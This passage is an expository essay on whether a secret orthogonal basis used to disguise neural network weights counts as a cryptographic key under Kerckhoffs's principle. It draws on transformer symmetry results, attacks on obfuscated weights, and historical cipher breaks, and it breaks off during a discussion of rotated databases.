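# Kerckhoffs's principle and the protection of model weights by a secret orthogonal basis

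## Secret keys, secret designs and what it means to hide a basis

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The rule has recently become relevant to neural networks, which multiply their inputs by large matrices of numbers called weights. These weights are expensive to train. A model's architecture, meaning its layers, their sizes and how they connect, is often public. The weights of a commercial model usually are not, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for it. Some designers therefore rewrite the weights in a secret coordinate system, or basis, in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged. They publish the method and withhold only the basis. It is an open question whether such a basis is a key in the cryptographer's sense or a disguise that reverse engineering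 can remove.

### The enemy knows the system

The principle comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. In *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, he listed six requirements for a cipher that an army would use for years. The first is that the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, even if it can be broken mathematically. The second, which became famous, is that the system must "not demand secrecy" and may fall into enemy hands without inconvenience, in the English version Gantmann and Akhawe give in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. The rest concern telegraphs, portability and ease of use.

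Kerckhoffs explained that he objected to secrecy of the system's material part (the tables, dictionaries and machines that every user has to carry), not of the key. The French army of his day relied on a code dictionary and could lose a copy in any engagement. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He granted that a public system could never be mathematically unbreakable, but thought practical security was enough.

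Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory, put the idea in mathematical form in 1949. He also corrected Kerckhoffs on that last point by showing that a public system with enough keys can hide its messages perfectly. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations. Each key i selects one transformation, T_i, which turns a message M into a cryptogram E = T_i M. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key was chosen. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the system to be discovered eventually. All the secrecy comes from the other keys the sender could have chosen. A family with only one member has no secrecy, because the analyst can apply the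 inverse.

A large family of possible keys is not enough either. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. But Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of enciphered English are normally enough to identify the right key, because English is so redundant. There are infinitely many rotations of a thousand-dimensional space, but by the same reasoning we can infer very little from their number alone about how well a secret rotation hides anything.

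Keys and designs differ mostly in practical ways. A key is small and random, few people need it, and its users can generate another if it is stolen. A design is large, many people have to know it, and replacing it after deployment is slow or impossible. An unsigned encyclopedia article, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, points out that anyone with a copy of a program can dump its memory or run it under a debugger. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the more general rule that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets, all easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people often forget that secrets should be easy to replace. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys essential, but he also called it a deceptive advantage that a commander should not count on in the confusion of a long campaign.

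A designer can still keep the design secret as well. The encyclopedia article quotes the security researcher Steve Bellovin, who wrote in 2009 that a secret design is one more hurdle for the enemy, and that British codebreakers lost time on the German Enigma machine because they did not know the wiring between its keyboard and its rotors. But he warned against relying on a secret design. Shannon proposed counting any doubt about the type of cipher as part of the key, which gives a way to measure how much this secrecy adds. If the enemy considers three types equally likely, the doubt is worth less than two bits of key.

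Secret-basis schemes fit Shannon's definition well. The weights are the message, a secret matrix is the key, and the rewritten weights are the cryptogram. A computer can draw the matrix at random from a short seed, and the owner can replace it by drawing another and rewriting the weights again. The basis therefore has the form of a key, and the designer can publish the method. This meets Kerckhoffs's second requirement, but a scheme can still fail his first if an attacker can work out the matrix from the rewritten weights or does not need it.

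### A rotation that cancels

The secret matrix in these schemes is often orthogonal, which means it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. A matrix R is orthogonal if RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying by Rᵀ therefore undoes multiplying by R.

Choi's *Secret Coordinates* starts with the smallest useful example, a network of two layers with nothing in between: y = BAx. The matrix A turns the input x into a hidden vector h = Ax, and B turns h into the output y. The owner draws a secret matrix R and releases A' = RA and B' = BRᵀ instead of A and B. Suppose that R has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which rotates the plane by about 53 degrees, and that the input is x = (1, 1).

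| | Original | Released |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | A = ((1, 2), (3, 1)) | A' = ((−1.8, 0.4), (2.6, 2.2)) |
| Second layer | B = ((1, 0), (2, 1)) | B' = ((0.6, 0.8), (0.4, 2.2)) |
| Hidden vector | h = (3, 4) | h' = (−1.4, 4.8) |
| Output | y = (3, 10) | y = (3, 10) |

The released matrices look nothing like the originals, and the hidden vector is different too. The output is the same: 0.6 × (−1.4) + 0.8 × 4.8 = 3, and 0.4 × (−1.4) + 2.2 × 4.8 = 10. It would be the same for any other input, because B'A' = BRᵀRA = BA. A change to the weights that leaves every output alone is function-preserving, and a publicly known recipe for such changes that depends on a secret matrix is one kind of keyed weight transform. (Other kinds hide the weights behind a secret permutation, scale or additive mask.)

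The hidden vector has length 5 in both columns because a rotation does not change length. Length is therefore an invariant of the transform, and anyone can read it.

Anyone who holds both A' and B' also has a complete working model and doesn't need R. The rotation hides the coordinates in which the owner trained the network, but not what the network computes. A scheme to stop people from using a stolen model has to withhold something besides the basis, such as one of the layers or the step that undoes the rotation.

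### Which transforms leave a transformer unchanged

Large language models are transformers, and a change of basis is harder to make in a transformer than between two bare matrices. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in an embedding table. This vector, the hidden state, then passes through a stack of blocks. Attention blocks carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Each block adds its result to the hidden state, and a normalisation step between blocks rescales the vector. A matrix called the head turns the final vector into scores for the next token.

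The central result on rotating the hidden state comes from work on making models smaller, not on secrecy. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that one can apply any orthogonal matrix Q to the hidden state of a suitable transformer without changing its output, provided the weights are adjusted to match. The embedding table W becomes WQ. Every matrix that reads from the hidden state gains a Qᵀ on its input side, every matrix that writes to it gains a Q on its output side, and the head removes the rotation at the end. The proof depends on the normalisation. RMSNorm, the usual kind, divides a vector by its length (up to a constant), and rotation preserves length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating after. Because each block adds its result to the hidden state, the same Q must be used from embedding to head. For a hidden state of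 width 4,096, Q is a single secret with about 8.4 million free parameters.

Most trained models, however, follow the normalisation with a separate learned gain for each coordinate, and a rotation mixes coordinates that the gains treat differently. A single gain shared by all coordinates causes no such problem. *QuaRot* (2024), another compression paper, first multiplies the separate gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, without changing the output. Ashkboos and colleagues do the same with LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation that also subtracts the mean. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) instead alters the model. Its ConjFormer design replaces the gains with one scalar and uses a short round of training to repair the damage.

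Rotations stop working inside the feed-forward blocks, which apply a nonlinear function to each number separately between one matrix and the next. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU is added between the two layers of the small network above, the original hidden vector (3, 4) passes through unchanged and the output is still (3, 10). The rotated vector (−1.4, 4.8) becomes (0, 4.8), which changes the output to (3.84, 10.56). Reordering the coordinates still works, because the function treats them all alike and the next matrix can restore their order. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, classify the parts of a transformer by the transformations they allow, and find that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, allows only reordering. ReLU allows somewhat more, including multiplying a coordinate by a positive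 number before the function and dividing by it afterwards. Llama-style models have gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two branches together. Only one branch passes through the nonlinear function, so an owner can rescale the coordinates of the other.

A rotation can still go between the activation function and the last feed-forward matrix. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which studies rotations to help store weights in fewer bits, notes that the weights cannot fully absorb this one. The program would have to apply it at run time, which would expose it unless some hardware hides it.

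Attention blocks seem at first to allow more than rotations. Each attention head computes a query and a key for every token, and the product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. A value vector carries the content, and an output matrix writes it back to the hidden state. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, so an owner can multiply one by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse without changing the model's function. The same is true of the value and output matrices. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that, except for some exceptional weights, these paired changes and reordering the heads are the only function-preserving changes in plain attention.

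Most current language models encode each token's position with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits the query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because these rotations come between the query and key matrices, a secret matrix and its inverse cancel only if the secret matrix commutes with all the rotations. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves only one angle and one scale to choose for each pair of coordinates. In a head of width 128, the number of free parameters on the query-key side falls from 16,384 with plain attention to 128 with RoPE.

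Many models also let several query heads share one key head, so their secrets can't be chosen independently. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) puts the combined effect of RoPE and key sharing at GD free parameters per layer instead of HD², where H is the number of heads, G the number of key groups and D the head width. With 32 heads, 8 groups and width 128, that is 1,024 instead of 524,288. RoPE does not restrict the value-output side, though heads that share a value must also share a secret. The global rotation Q still disguises the query and key matrices on the side that faces the hidden state. The room for secrets therefore varies a good deal between parts of a modern transformer, and only some of those secrets can be described as a random orthogonal matrix.

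A badly chosen invertible matrix can also inflate some numbers and shrink others until rounding errors matter, since models usually store their weights in 16 bits. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026), which multiplies weight matrices on both sides by secret "key matrices", adds a parameter just to limit their size. Orthogonal matrices avoid most of this problem because they preserve lengths.

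### Who holds what

Whether a secret transform protects anything depends on what the attacker already has. Most of the literature on stolen weights assumes that a company takes a public checkpoint, such as the released weights of a Llama or Qwen model, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on its own data. The company then puts the model on a phone or computer whose owner might try to steal the weights. Because the checkpoint is public, the company only has to protect the private update, which is the difference between the new weights and the checkpoint.

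The device may contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone. A TEE is a hardware-isolated part of the processor that the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Running the whole model inside the TEE can be up to fifty times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). Designers therefore leave the heavy matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics processor and keep the secrets and the lighter work in the TEE.

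*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The TEE disguises a weight matrix W as W̃ and sends it to the graphics processor with an input X. The processor returns the product XW̃, which the TEE corrects to XW. The correction must take far less computation than the original multiplication, since otherwise the TEE could do the multiplication itself, and this severely limits the choice of transforms. A rotation that cancels between one layer and the next needs no such correction, but the complete set of files is then a working model, as in the small example.

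Their attacker owns the device and lets the protocol run correctly while recording everything that leaves the TEE. This attacker knows the architecture, can identify the public checkpoint by standard fingerprinting methods, and can query the model to collect a small set of labelled examples, typically less than 1% of the original training data. W itself, the corrected products and the current key stay hidden. The usual defence is to change the secret every few rounds, so the recordings contain several different disguises of the same weights. Zhang's group and Zhou's both exclude attacks on the TEE hardware, such as reading secrets from timing or power use, and Zhou's also excludes newer graphics processors with their own protected modes. Their results on the mathematics of disguise therefore assume that the TEE doesn't leak. If it did, the attacker would get the key whichever transform was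 used.

The public checkpoint matters because an attacker can compare it with the disguised weights. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) gives an example from an earlier scheme called STIP, in which the user draws a secret permutation, the model's owner applies it to the weights, and a third party runs the result. If the original weights are public, the third party can compare the two versions and solve for the permutation. Fine-tuning makes the comparison inexact because the attacker has the checkpoint but not the private update.

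In some schemes the roles are reversed. The client holds the secret and the server is the adversary, because the client wants to keep the text of a request from the company that runs the model. ConjFormer is one such scheme. The base model is public, the client keeps the embedding table and the head locally, and the server sees only rotated vectors and rotated weights. A scheme can protect the client's text well without protecting a proprietary model, so evidence about one kind of scheme does not automatically apply to the other.

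### What the attacker is after

An attacker's most demanding goal is to recover the exact weights in their original coordinates, but few thieves need that much. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, the attacker tries to build a surrogate model whose accuracy is no more than a fixed tolerance below the protected model's, whether or not the weights match. This is the natural goal for someone who wants to use or sell the model, and partly recovered weights may be a good enough starting point for training.

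Other goals concern what people do with weights after they have them. Merging combines two models by averaging or adding their weights, and it works only if both models use the same coordinates. In the small network, the original pair (A, B) and the released pair (A', B') compute the same function and both return (3, 10) for the input (1, 1), but a network built from the averages of the two pairs returns (2.4, 8). A secret basis can therefore spoil a merge while leaving the model fully usable. Editing means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting selected weights, and Choi's "secret coordinates" are meant to make low-effort edits of this kind hard for anyone without the key. Finally, an attacker may want to read a client's text by recovering the words behind the hidden vectors. This may require the rotation, or lengths and other invariants may reveal enough.

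The usual measure of protection for stolen models is the black-box baseline. Zhang and colleagues imagine the whole model inside the TEE, so that the attacker sees only its answers. The attacker can still download the public checkpoint, query the protected model and train a surrogate on the replies. No scheme that leaves the model open to queries can prevent this, so they treat the baseline as the upper limit of protection. A disguise protects the model fully if an attacker who also has the disguised weights does no better. In their experiments on stealing models, attackers with the unprotected weights reached 4.24 times the accuracy of attackers at the baseline. For membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, the figure was only 1.36 times, so a disguise can provide much less benefit there.

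The baseline and the win condition that Zhou's group use can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a protected model has 90% accuracy, the baseline is 60%, and an attack on the disguised weights yields a surrogate with 80%. With a tolerance of five points, the attacker loses the game, even though the surrogate's 20-point gain over the baseline shows that the disguised weights leaked a great deal. The comparison with the baseline can also mislead when the public checkpoint is already good at the task. The baseline is then close to the protected model's own accuracy, which leaves little to steal, so even a poor disguise may appear to match the baseline.

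The baseline also depends on what the model returns. Zhang and colleagues assume that it returns only a label, such as the name of the object in a photograph, and they found this to be true of all 24 popular Android apps they checked. A language model returns whole passages of text, from which an attacker can presumably learn more per question, so a figure for image classifiers is a poor guide to the baseline for a chatbot. For some goals, this kind of baseline is the wrong comparison. Somebody who has only a model's answers has no weights to merge or edit, and the server that tries to read a client's text already has the public model. The work needed for a merge or an edit should instead be compared with the work it would take with the key, and the server's success with the number of words it could guess without the hidden vectors.

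## The case that a secret basis is a sound key

Designers who protect weights with a secret basis can argue that this is not "security by obscurity", in which a system is safe only while nobody knows how it works, because they publish the method and withhold only a random secret, which can differ between deployments. Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025), in *Keys in the Weights*, place their scheme in the "Kerckhoffs–Shannon tradition of public algorithms with secret keys". *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* states flatly that an attacker without its key matrices cannot recover the token permutation that those matrices hide.

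A random basis has the practical advantages that a key has over a secret design. Many users can share one program if each has a different key, as the textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023) points out. A basis is also quick to replace. *ObfuscaTune* (2024), a scheme for running a company's model on a client's private data, draws new random matrices every hour or after a set number of queries. Rewriting the 1.5 billion weights of GPT2-XL takes less than ten seconds on a mid-range graphics processor. ConjFormer, by Yukhimchuk and colleagues, gives each client or deployment its own key, so a leaked key exposes only the sessions that used it.

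The textbook gives another reason for publishing a design, which is that outside experts can look for weaknesses, and confidence grows when they look hard and find none. Publication does not guarantee this scrutiny, and most of the schemes discussed here have not had much of it because they date from 2024 or later.

Okatan's group offers some evidence that a wrong basis is useless. They trained small transformers to copy strings of characters, using the same architecture and data but different random seeds. In each model, an encoder turns the string into hidden vectors and a decoder turns the vectors back into a string. Decoders got about 98% of characters right with vectors from their own encoder, and about 1% with vectors from another model's encoder, which is chance for a vocabulary of 86 symbols. The secret here is the basis that training produced, not a rotation applied afterwards. The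 experiment shows what happens to an eavesdropper who does not try to find the right basis, but it does not measure how hard the basis is to find. The group acknowledges that an attacker with matching strings and vectors might learn to translate between models, and that no reduction to a known hard problem supports the scheme.

### How many keys there are

An orthogonal matrix of dimension d has d² entries, but its designer cannot choose them all freely. Each of the d columns must have length one, and each of the d(d−1)/2 pairs of columns must be at right angles. Subtracting these conditions leaves

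d² − d − d(d−1)/2 = d(d−1)/2

degrees of freedom. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, has a hidden state of width 2,048, which gives 2,096,128 free parameters, or about 2.1 million. Even if each of them contributed only one bit, the key would be 2.1 million bits long. Ordinary encryption keys have 128 or 256.

Designers of permutation schemes also count the possible keys. *CENTAUR* (2024), which shuffles the coordinates of hidden vectors, lists a "huge secret key space" of 768! orderings, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁴, as a reason why its permutations are hard to crack. Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, permute a model's vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible permutations has almost 600,000 digits. They say their scheme's security rests on a "large combinatorial space", whereas homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on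 encrypted data, relies on problems from lattice and number theory.

Nobody can try all those permutations. But the textbook states that a key space too large for exhaustive search is necessary for security but not sufficient, as the simple substitution cipher shows. Permuted hidden states have the same weakness. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) cites a matching attack that recovered nearly 100% of prompts, with work that grows only linearly with the size of the problem.

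An attacker who can tell when a guess is partly right can find the key in a large key space without trying most of the keys. Buban and colleagues describe a search of this kind, which swaps two tokens at a time and keeps the swap if the decoded text becomes more plausible, judged by word frequencies or by another language model. They argue that the search would still take a lot of computation for a large vocabulary, but they don't report testing it, and their benchmarks cover only speed and fidelity to the original model.

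Rotations are especially vulnerable to this kind of feedback. In a good conventional cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces nonsense. But if two rotations T and S are close, TW and SW are close too, so an almost correct rotation gives back almost correct weights. An attacker who has any way of scoring a guess can therefore hope to improve it gradually.

The count can also overstate the number of keys in use. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) considers shuffling a network's parameters in an order that depends on a device's fingerprint. A small image model has over ten million parameters, which can be ordered in more than (10⁷)! ways, but a 256-bit fingerprint can select at most 2²⁵⁶ of these orders, and an attacker would search the fingerprints instead. Likewise, a computer that generates a rotation from a seed can produce at most one rotation per seed. A 256-bit seed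 is long enough to make the search hopeless, provided the seed is unpredictable.

In *Keys in the Weights*, Okatan and colleagues retrained their first model with the same seed on a different device and got exactly the same weights. Their threat model treats the architecture, data and training recipe as public, so an attacker who guessed the seed, which was 111, could rebuild the whole "key".

### Why one rotated matrix favours no candidate

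A better argument for this view than the size of the key space concerns what an attacker can learn from the rotated weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a system in which many participants run one model, each holding a few layers, and random transforms stop participants from assembling pieces collected at different times. The system draws orthogonal matrices from the Haar distribution, the uniform distribution over all rotations and reflections. Its defining property is that if T is a random draw and U and V are any fixed orthogonal matrices, then UTV has the same distribution as T. To draw a matrix, the program fills a square matrix with normally distributed random numbers, extracts an orthogonal matrix by a standard factorisation, and corrects the signs.

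Suppose an attacker sees one rotated matrix, W' = TW, and knows neither T nor W. For any orthogonal matrix V,

W' = TW = (TV)(VᵀW).

The same W' could therefore have come from the original weights VᵀW and the rotation TV, which is exactly as likely as T under the Haar distribution. Long and colleagues conclude that "all candidates for T are equally likely". They grant that the rotation preserves W's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs, and its right singular vectors, which give the input directions of the stretching. The rotation scrambles only the corresponding output directions.

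In simulation, the cosine similarity between the rotated matrices and the originals was close to zero, as it would be for two unrelated random matrices. This rules out an accidentally weak rotation, but a rotation that removes any resemblance to the original can still be easy to undo.

*Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (2024) gives a proof with the same structure. A client holds data X and the first layer W₁ of a network, and a server receives only their product XW₁. If the client had held XU and UᵀW₁ instead, for any orthogonal U, the server would have received the same product, because UUᵀ is the identity. The proof shows by induction that the server also receives the same values in both cases at every later step of training, so infinitely many datasets are consistent with everything it receives.

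Shannon called a cipher pure if all its keys are equally likely and if enciphering with one key, deciphering with a second and enciphering with a third always has the same effect as enciphering with some single key. Haar-random rotations satisfy both conditions, because the Haar distribution is uniform and any product of rotations and reflections is another rotation or reflection. Shannon assumed a finite number of keys, but the reasoning carries over. He showed that an enemy who intercepts a cryptogram from a pure cipher learns only which class of messages the original belongs to. Within that class, the relative probabilities of the messages are the same as before the interception.

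For a rotated matrix, the class contains all matrices whose columns have the same lengths and the same angles between them. The Haar argument correctly shows that W' gives the attacker no further help in choosing within this class, but it does not account for what the attacker believed beforehand.

### What the attacker already knows

Bayes' rule makes the missing assumption visible. Let p(W) be the probability, or strictly the density, that the attacker assigns to original weights W before seeing anything. Since every T was equally likely, the probability of a candidate T after seeing W' is

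p(T | W') ∝ p(TᵀW').

An attacker who undoes a candidate T gets the matrix TᵀW', so the candidate is as plausible as the weights it produces. All candidates are equally likely only if the attacker initially considers W and every rotation of W equally plausible. Long's group needs this assumption but does not state it.

The small network from the previous section shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing something about the original weights. The released first layer was A' = ((−1.8, 0.4), (2.6, 2.2)). Its columns are two arrows of lengths √10 and √5 with an angle of 45 degrees between them. An attacker who knows nothing else can rotate or mirror this pair of arrows, and has no reason to prefer one position to another. If the attacker learns that the original weights were positive whole numbers, only two matrices with these lengths and this angle remain, even though the owner drew the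 rotation without bias from an infinite set. They are the original, ((1, 2), (3, 1)), and the original with its rows exchanged, ((3, 1), (1, 2)).

Real weights are not whole numbers, but attackers often know something more useful about them. In the extreme case, an attacker knows some original vectors and their rotated versions, and can mount what cryptographers call a known-plaintext attack. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* requires any reasonable encryption scheme to withstand this attack, because some messages are easy to guess and others eventually become public. A fixed rotation cannot withstand it, because each independent pair narrows the set of possible keys. With d = 2,048, the first pair removes 2,047 of the 2.1 million degrees of freedom, the second removes 2,046, and so on. After 2,047 independent pairs, only two candidates remain, a rotation and a reflection.

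Long's group describes the same weakness in its own system. If the same inputs pass through the model at two different times, an attacker who records the hidden vectors each time can solve linear equations for the transform that connects them. The group replies that matching inputs are very unlikely to occur by chance, and that the other participants could detect someone who forced a match. That may well be true, but it means the protocol protects the rotation by keeping known pairs away from the attacker.

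An attacker facing a fine-tuned model may have partial knowledge of the original weights. If the attacker has the public checkpoint, they know that the original weights are probably close to it, so candidate bases that bring W' near the checkpoint are more plausible than the rest. How much this narrows the choice depends on the size and shape of the private update and has to be measured experimentally. Yukhimchuk and colleagues accept that their rotation leaves the attacker with the task of recovering the basis, and they state that ConjFormer is not a cryptographic mechanism. They also describe the *Just a Simple Transformation* result as showing that, in a simple linear regression, an attacker cannot recover the client's data without knowing the distribution it came from.

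The one-time pad, the classic perfectly secret cipher, also uses a uniformly random key but does not need this condition, because every message is possible given the cryptogram. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. A single rotation of the hidden state in Llama 3.2 1B has 2.1 million free parameters and disguises roughly a billion weights, almost 500 per parameter. Conventional ciphers also use short keys for long messages, so the shortage does not by itself make the rotation insecure. But the security of those ciphers depends on finding the key taking too much work, and the Haar argument includes no estimate of that work. The argument would be just as valid against an attacker with unlimited computing power, provided that the attacker knew nothing about the weights.

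### A rotation added to a hardware lock

A design for locked AI chips shows how a rotation can help protect a key, and how knowledge of trained networks can undermine one. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) releases all of a model's parameters in a form that works properly only on a chip containing a secret key. The chip stores the key in tamper-proof memory or derives it from a physical feature of the hardware. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, has every released parameter and a small part of the training data, and can query a working copy, but cannot read the key or run other models on the licensed chip. The design follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely, since only the key, a string of bits, is secret.

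The key controls a permutation inside one feed-forward block. The chip shuffles selected intermediate values in groups of 16, and the next weight matrix, which the owner adjusted in advance, undoes the shuffle. With the wrong key, the values arrive in the wrong places. Large models tolerate a good deal of random damage, so Li and colleagues designed LLA to shuffle the neurons that contribute most to outliers. These are a few features in trained language models that have abnormally large values and matter far more than the others. In one study they cite, suppressing six top outliers in Llama-7B did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of normal weights.

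This choice creates a weakness. An attacker can mute or flip the protected neurons one by one, see which of them change the output most, and then try all the arrangements of those few until the model behaves like the working copy. The remaining neurons hardly affect the output, so the attacker can leave most of the key wrong, and making the key long gives little protection.

The rotation is meant to stop this attack. Before the chip applies the secret permutation, the program multiplies the protected values by a randomised Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries differ only in sign. In four dimensions, such a matrix can turn the values (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The vector's length is still 8, but no coordinate stands out. Each part of the key now has a similar effect on the output, and the effects depend on one another. This dependence matters because an attacker who could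 test each group of 16 neurons separately would have only about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders to try per group, and adding more groups would barely increase the difficulty.

However, the rotation in LLA is public. The program has to apply it explicitly between the activation function and the locked step, so it appears in the released model, and only the permutation is hidden. LLA is therefore evidence that a public rotation can strengthen a secret permutation, but it does not test whether a rotation can itself serve as the key.

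Li's group tested the lock on four language models of roughly four to eight billion parameters, with between 256 and 8,192 protected neurons. Random wrong keys made the models unusable in every configuration, whereas wrong keys for an earlier locking method, HPNN, usually caused only slight damage. Locking with 7,168 key bits added less than 0.1% to the computation. The group then attacked the lock in two ways, by evolving candidate keys and by using gradient descent to adjust an approximate permutation to match the working model's outputs. The second method worked better. The best of three attempts, each limited to two hours, returned at most 86% of the neurons to their original positions when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were.

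These figures support the claim that longer keys are harder to recover, but they would worry a cryptographer. Random guessing places about 6% of the neurons correctly in a group of 16, so the attack revealed a good deal about the key in two hours on a workstation with one graphics card. The paper doesn't estimate what a much larger budget would achieve. It does concede that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the whole protected block, which would make the key irrelevant.

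The evidence for the rotation itself is narrower. Some of 100 random keys left a model working fairly well without the rotation, because they happened to keep most of the critical neurons in place, but every random key failed once the rotation was added. The experiments tested recovery attacks only on versions with the rotation, so they do not show how much it slows an attacker. The rotation was also not enough to protect a weaker kind of key, which flips the signs of values instead of reordering them. For one of the models, the gradient attack recovered every bit of that key in several settings.

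Outliers also count against the assumption behind the Haar argument. They tend to sit in the same coordinates from layer to layer, so a network's original basis does not look like a random rotation of itself. Even an attacker who has never seen a checkpoint therefore has some reason to prefer candidates in which a few coordinates stand out, though Long's group did not measure how much this would help. Defenders of a secret basis must show that nothing the attacker already has narrows the choice of basis, including such regularities of trained weights, public checkpoints, known pairs of original and rotated vectors, and other matrices disguised with the same secret.

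## The case that the record of broken schemes predicts recovery

Sceptics of secret-basis schemes can argue from history instead of from the mathematics of rotations. Designers have often hidden something valuable behind a secret transformation and argued that it was safe, usually because there were very many possible secrets, or because each piece of the disguised system was consistent with many of them. Attackers recovered the secret anyway, with far less work than those numbers suggested. Designers who protect model weights make much the same arguments today. An outsider might therefore trust that record more than the arguments, and expect somebody to recover the basis once enough people try.

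The strength of this argument depends on which failures one counts. Some of the most famous involve ciphers whose whole design was secret, unlike a secret-basis scheme. Schemes that used a secret linear transformation inside a public algorithm are a much closer comparison, and some of these have also been broken.

### Secret ciphers that came out

GSM, the mobile phone standard of the 1990s, encrypted calls with a cipher called A5/1, whose design the industry kept secret. The British security researcher Ross Anderson posted an outline of it in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno worked out the full design from a handset. Soon afterwards Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner showed that, after a large one-off precomputation, a PC could find the key in about a second from the cipher's output for two minutes of a call. A later attack needed only the encrypted call, because phones add error-correcting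 codes before they encrypt, which makes the plaintext partly predictable (Schulz, Loch and Hollick, *Practical Known-Plaintext Attacks against Physical Layer Security in Wireless MIMO Systems*, 2014).

The MIFARE Classic, a contactless card for public transport and office doors, used a secret cipher called Crypto-1 with a 48-bit key. In 2007 and 2008 Karsten Nohl and colleagues photographed the layers of the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the circuit. A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the same cipher by studying how cards and readers communicate. The group could then recover a key in under a second from one or two authentication attempts.

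The film industry protected DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS) and disclosed its design only to licensed player makers. In 1999 a small group of programmers reverse-engineered a software player and released a program that decrypted discs. Frank Stevenson then analysed the cipher and found that its 40-bit key offered even less protection than its length implied, because he could recover a disc's key in about 2²⁵ steps.

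The ciphers in TETRA, a radio standard for police forces and infrastructure operators, were secret from the 1990s until 2023, when the Dutch firm Midnight Blue published designs it had extracted from a Motorola radio. One of the ciphers, TEA1, cuts its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which leaves few enough possible keys for an ordinary computer to try them all.

The design of CSS stayed secret for about three years and that of TEA1 for more than 25, which delayed attackers but also kept customers from finding out how weak the ciphers were. But exposure does not always lead to a break. Midnight Blue found no comparable shortcut in TEA2, another TETRA cipher. After the US government declassified its Skipjack cipher in 1998, cryptanalysts soon attacked a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but they found no practical attack on the full cipher.

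These cases support Kerckhoffs's advice not to rely on a secret design. A designer who publishes the method and keeps only the basis secret has already followed that advice. The cases would apply more directly to a company that shipped the same basis in every copy of its model, since that basis would be as widespread and as hard to replace as a secret cipher.

### From the Hill cipher to rotated databases

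In 1929, the American mathematician Lester Hill published a cipher that is close to a secret change of basis. The sender turns letters into numbers (A = 0 to Z = 25), groups them into blocks of n, and multiplies each block by a secret n × n matrix K, keeping only the remainder after division by 26. The receiver multiplies by the inverse of K. With n = 2 and K = ((3, 3), (2, 5)), the message DOIT becomes ZYDH.

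An eavesdropper who learns that ZYDH stands for DOIT has two plaintext blocks, (3, 14) and (8, 19), and the matching ciphertext blocks, (25, 24) and (3, 7). If P is the matrix with the plaintext blocks as its columns and C the matrix with the ciphertext blocks as its columns, then C = KP, and so

K = CP⁻¹ (mod 26).

The calculation gives the key, ((3, 3), (2, 5)), and the eavesdropper can read everything else sent with it. Blocks of ten letters allow about 10¹⁴¹ usable keys, but ten independent blocks of known text, or 100 letters, are enough to find the right one.

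The classic attack on the Hill cipher uses known pairs, but an attacker can also exploit the regularity of language. Each row of the decrypting matrix produces one letter of every block by itself, so the attacker can try rows separately and keep those that produce letters with roughly the frequencies of English. For n = 3, this means testing 17,576 possible rows instead of more than five trillion matrices.

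Researchers in data mining later used secret rotations to protect databases. Suppose a hospital wants an outside firm to find groups of similar patients without seeing their records. The hospital treats each record as a vector x and hands over y = Rx, where R is a secret rotation. The rotation preserves distances between records, so many clustering and classification methods give the same results as they would on the original records. Keke Chen and Ling Liu proposed this kind of protection for classification in 2005.

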